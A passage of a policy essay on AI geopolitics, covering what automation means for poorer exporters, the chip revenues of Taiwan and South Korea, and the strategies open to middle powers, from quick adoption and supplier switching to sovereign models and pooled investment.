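
The IMF scenarios miss most of this because they model AI as a gain in productivity everywhere, not as a competitor for the work that poorer countries sell. They also classify administrative and support services, which include call centres, as non-traded. That may be reasonable for the United States, but it leaves out one of the Philippines' main exports. They do classify software as a traded, AI-intensive sector, with an exposure of 0.72 in emerging Asia and 0.77 to 0.85 in rich countries. India's preparedness score is 0.49, compared with 0.77 for the United States. India therefore sells work that is almost as exposed as America's, and it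 is less ready to adapt.

Few workplace interactions with AI fully automate a task, which suggests that Indian companies won't lose business immediately. Clients still need people to specify work, check it and handle exceptions, and Indian companies can sell those services. Microsoft's October 2026 buyout offer to about 60,000 employees covered the United States, Canada, Britain and India, so jobs are under pressure both in India and in countries that buy its services.

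Factory work could also return to rich countries, but probably in stages. If a robot costs $50,000 a year and its cost halves every three years, it becomes cheaper than a worker who costs $15,000 a year after about five years, and cheaper than one who costs $2,000 after about fourteen. Middle-income countries with factories would face the competition first. They could buy robots themselves, as China already does, and keep the factories but lose the jobs. Poorer countries would have more time, but Coefficient Giving sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry should become more competitive once rich countries and China can automate the same work.

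### Chip suppliers

South Korea and Taiwan earn income from AI more directly, because they sell chips and memory, which every new data centre needs. Le Courrier du Vietnam reports that Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about three-quarters of it (roughly $34 billion) in processors and other chips. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. If the other three divide their spending in the same way, the four companies will spend over $500 billion on chips.

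Much of this money goes first to American designers such as Nvidia, then to TSMC and the South Korean memory companies. The split isn't public, but the suppliers seem to have a strong position. Rising memory prices have increased Microsoft's costs, moving income from an American buyer to SK Hynix and Samsung, but also to the American company Micron. Late deliveries were the only reason Microsoft cut its planned investment for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion.

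The IMF scenarios can't capture this gain either, because they model the use of AI and not the rush to build it. Taiwan isn't on the paper's list of countries, so it falls into a residual group that is assigned the preparedness and exposure of low-income countries. Those assumptions fit Taiwan poorly, since it makes almost all of the most advanced chips.

Foreign investors own large stakes in TSMC and Samsung, so some of the profit leaves Taiwan and South Korea, but the wages, taxes and orders to local suppliers stay. South Korea is also gaining as a user of AI. Adoption there rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in a single quarter, the largest rise of any country.

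Taiwan and South Korea are the clearest case of AI income going to countries other than the United States and China, and both are already rich. Their AI income depends on a few American companies continuing to spend at the current rate. Microsoft is developing its own AI chip, the Maia 300, for use from 2027. That threatens Nvidia more than Taiwan or South Korea, because Microsoft will still need other companies to manufacture the chip and supply its memory.

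## What states outside the United States and China can do

Taiwan and South Korea earn a lot from AI, but neither could become a pole on that income alone. A multipolar order needs at least one more state, or a bloc that can act like a single state, with total resources near those of the United States and China. On the IMF figures used earlier, the EU is the only other economy of that size. The EU, Japan and India together would produce $24 trillion to $28 trillion, about as much as the United States. So the resources for another pole exist, but 29 governments control them.

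Middle powers, states with substantial economic or technical weight that can't match the United States or China in AI on their own, could also settle for better terms from one of the two. Most proposals written for them have this goal.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of each option depends on how AI develops. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, sort the possibilities by two variables: the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium, meaning the best systems' lead over cheaper ones. "Chokepoint World" combines fast progress with a large premium. The names of the other three scenarios suggest this arrangement:

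| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, the companies learn to block distillation and protect their methods, and American export controls help preserve the lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese systems then grows quickly. The United States has the motive and the means to restrict the best models, and allied governments may lobby to get their own agencies access while the public gets much less. The best option for some middle powers is to hold something that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

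The premium that frontier AI offers over open models limits what a country should concede to keep access. Suppose a country gains 100 a year from frontier AI and could gain 90 from an open model. Losing frontier access would reduce its gains by 10 a year, so it should concede no more than that. If the open model were worth only 40, Washington could demand concessions worth up to 60.

Where the premium is small, a country does best by using cheap models. Fast progress would hurt countries whose companies and ministries change slowly, while slow progress would give them time to catch up. Where the premium is large but progress is slow, a country that loses access falls behind gradually and has time to negotiate or build a substitute.

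Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the pace of progress and the leader's advantage aren't fully independent, since heavy spending on compute may increase both. That makes Chokepoint World and Adopt for Advantage more likely than the other two scenarios. At the current pace of progress, open models' lag of three to seven months puts the world somewhere between Chokepoint World and Transform or Die.

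### Carney's speech and the response to the June cut-off

*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations think tank, summarises Mark Carney's January 2026 speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos as a call for middle powers to work together to avoid being crushed by the coercion of larger ones. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t fall for the middle-power mirage* agrees with Carney that the old order has ruptured but calls cooperation among middle powers "an aspiration rather than an achievable reality". It expects these countries to keep working with both the United States and China, although they trust neither.

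The June cut-off was a hard test of the Atlantic Council's prediction. Less than two weeks earlier, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Partnership gave them no protection when the American order came. Governments then moved in several directions:

- In late June the EU joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership. France had at first opposed this.
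- On 30 July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI.
- By October, 20 countries and the EU had called jointly for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the group, which included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UAE.
- Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI.

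The first two come from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) and the others from Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain stayed out of the joint statement and announced its own measures, including stronger cyber defence. The cut-off can't explain all of this activity, because some of it began before June. The EU, for example, had announced its gigafactory programme in February 2025. But the fastest move by a large ally was towards Washington, and the joint statement commits nobody to spend money. So far, events seem to fit the Atlantic Council's prediction better than Carney's hope.

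### Adopting AI quickly

The cheapest option is to let others pay for frontier models and focus on using them. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that middle powers can still lead in using AI because they have working economies and bureaucracies to transform. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada leave AGI to others and pursue narrower uses, such as automating farm work or making shipbuilding more productive.

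The UAE leads the world in adoption, but it is too small to become a pole whatever this does for its output.

If better use of AI let the EU grow one percentage point faster than the United States for 20 years, its economy would go from 66% of America's size to about 80%. India is much further back, and starting from $4 trillion and growing at 6% a year against America's 2%, it would need more than 30 years to reach half of American output. Fast adoption could therefore strengthen Europe's claim to be a center of economic power alongside the United States and China, and might eventually make India one, but only if the gains are large, last for decades and the United States doesn't gain as much.

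Adoption also leaves a country exposed to its supplier. A country could limit this risk by using only open models, but Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks a responsible middle power shouldn't give up access to the very best AI, because the chance of needing it for at least some purposes is too high.

### Threatening to switch suppliers

Countries that can buy AI elsewhere have more bargaining power. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that small groups of countries, such as India, France and Japan, build enough AI capability together to credibly threaten to switch suppliers. If Washington restricted models or chips, the group could move to open-weight models or to European processors based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design. The fear of losing such a large market would lead to better terms, including more technology transfer.

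The threat is fairly believable for models, since good open ones exist. It is much weaker for chips, because a new processor design still needs a factory, and the best factories depend on tools that American rules cover.

Kazakhstan is working with both the United States and China. Its AI minister visited Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became one of 29 founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley", as well as record Chinese direct investment of $2.8 billion in 2025. The Chinese money came before either membership, and the Nvidia deal may have too, so neither is good evidence that joining both groups attracts investment.

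The State Department says that countries can't be trusted members of Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in rival initiatives. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft American letter that ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters couldn't establish whether officials would send it. The draft doesn't name China, and Brookings says the wording could also cover an independent project among American allies.

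The United States has some reason to be generous to other states for now. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership at the frontier as a narrow and probably shrinking window for shaping how AI spreads. China has no network of allies comparable to America's, so it needs to court third countries, which gives them some power. But this power, like the brokers' influence in Tran's theory, depends on there being two rivals, so it could weaken both countries' hold over other states without adding a third pole.

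### Holding a step in the supply chain

In Chatham House's version of this strategy, which it calls specialisation, a state concentrates its resources on one segment of AI production until others can't do without it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such leverage would be valuable in almost every future, and most valuable if AI seriously threatens middle powers. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s, which took decades to produce results. However, the United States still uses licences to control where many of Taiwan's chips go.

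Forethought, in its newsletter, argues that the United States needs the help of liberal democracies with influence over AI to beat China. It advises these countries to provide that help but insist on continued access to frontier AI and new military technology in return. It warns that without such a bargain the United States could end up producing 99% of world GDP, and it admits that securing the reward is the hard part.

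Timing is part of the difficulty. Allies have the most to offer while the contest with China is undecided and American companies still need Dutch machines and Korean memory. If the United States wins, or its AI systems learn to design substitutes, the allies will have less to withhold when they want the promise kept.

Brookings advises against using the lithography, optics, wafers and memory supplied by Europe, Japan and South Korea as tools of pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) also prefers trusted partnerships built on complementary strengths to seeking independence. A supplier may not need to threaten anyone, since its customers already know what they would lose. With or without threats, the supplier gets better treatment from the United States or China but doesn't become a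 comparable power.

### National models and "sovereign AI"

Japan's main national effort is Noetra, which develops models for robots and other machines. Investors include 44 companies and organisations, and its researchers include staff from Sony, Honda and SoftBank. Noetra plans to build a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, less than 0.5% of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. It plans to deliver a general model around fiscal 2028 and one for robots around fiscal 2030, so there are no results to judge yet.

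South Korea has achieved more. Its government supports competing groups of domestic companies, and its science ministry, using Epoch AI's list, counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese. Four more joined the list in the first half of 2026. Brookings considers this striking given the resources involved, though the models aren't as good as the best. France's Mistral, the leading European developer, increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

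Countries want their own models for reasons besides power. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that OpenAI's GPT-4 described Dokdo, a group of islands, as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts Seoul's position and encouraged Korean work on domestic models. Singapore's SEA-LION models reportedly handle Indonesian languages better than the leading commercial ones. A model some way behind the frontier can reflect a country's positions and handle its languages.

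Companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, according to Yew and colleagues, who reproduce a world map of such projects from a 2024 Nvidia investor presentation. Critics they cite argue that these products hide a continuing dependence on American companies while letting governments appear to pursue independence. A "sovereign" data centre in Malaysia, for example, would still need American licences for its next Nvidia chips.

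Yew and colleagues compare this with oil in the twentieth-century Middle East. Concession agreements gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land, so a state could be formally sovereign while a foreign company controlled its main resource. The researchers recommend measuring how much technology sellers actually transfer and tracking the data that flows back to the sellers.

They also point out that the comparison fails in one respect, because oil companies came to buy something in the ground, while AI companies come to sell something that any country could host. This makes the analogy less hopeful for buyers of AI than it first appears. By 1973 the oil states had won control of their fields and were coordinating production, and the oil kept its value. A government that seized a foreign-owned data centre would get ageing chips that made up a smaller share of the world's computing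 power each year. The oil precedent fits countries that own mines or chip factories much better.

### Pooling money, chips and customers

A group of middle powers could instead share the cost. ECFR proposes a club of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund joint research into alternatives to today's methods, open their data centres to one another, and offer poorer countries a choice besides American and Chinese AI.

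The EU's gigafactories are the closest thing to shared infrastructure so far. Governments will contribute up to €10 billion, half of it from the EU, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. Together that would total €30 billion (about $35 billion), or about 5% of the more than $700 billion that five American companies may invest in 2026 alone. The first sites won't open until about mid-2028. Broadband Breakfast's *Europe’s ‘Middle Powers’ Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026) reports that Anton Leicht, speaking on a panel, blamed Europe's cautious investors and its reliance on public money.

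In an interview that Tom Reed posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leicht suggests that a serious attempt by a group of allied democracies to build their own frontier models would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or 0.7% of the EU's GDP if the EU paid for all of it. It is less than a fifth of what the five American companies plan to invest this year, although much of their spending serves cloud customers and would not be needed just to train a model.

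Brookings, with a more modest goal, argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology, data and customers to keep meaningful choices open, but should not try to match the leaders at everything. It recommends that they concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who controls the software. Competing on price would fail, because China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Even this plan needs several hundred billion dollars, but existing European and national schemes can plausibly supply only tens of billions.

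Brookings' most practical idea is to use money that governments already spend. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed 1% of that to AI from the club's members, suppliers would get €20 billion of orders a year, twice the public money for the gigafactories. Binding orders would also let companies borrow against future revenue.

Supporters of pooling often cite Airbus, which European countries created because none could compete alone with American aircraft makers. Brookings attributes Airbus's success to its having its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers who placed binding orders. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a rival to the American hyperscalers.

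Airbus had two advantages that an AI consortium would lack. First, an airliner design can sell for decades, while a frontier model may lose its lead within months, so the partners would have to keep agreeing on large new payments. Second, the first Airbus used American engines, and Washington did not try to stop the project. Brookings expects that the United States might respond to an AI club by placing conditions on advanced chips or using its security ties to discourage members. A club that trained its model on American chips would be open to that pressure.

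Pooling is the only one of these options that could soon produce a new pole, because only pooling combines resources on the necessary scale. But a joint AI project would not be enough. Airbus made Europe a match for the United States in airliners but not in world power. Brookings' design lets members keep their own projects with American or Chinese companies, which makes the group easier to join but less able to act as one state. The EU comes closest to acting as one, but changes to its long-term budget need unanimous agreement, and new sources of revenue also need national ratification. To become a pole, the EU would have to settle its disagreements over budgets and revenue and share decisions on defence.
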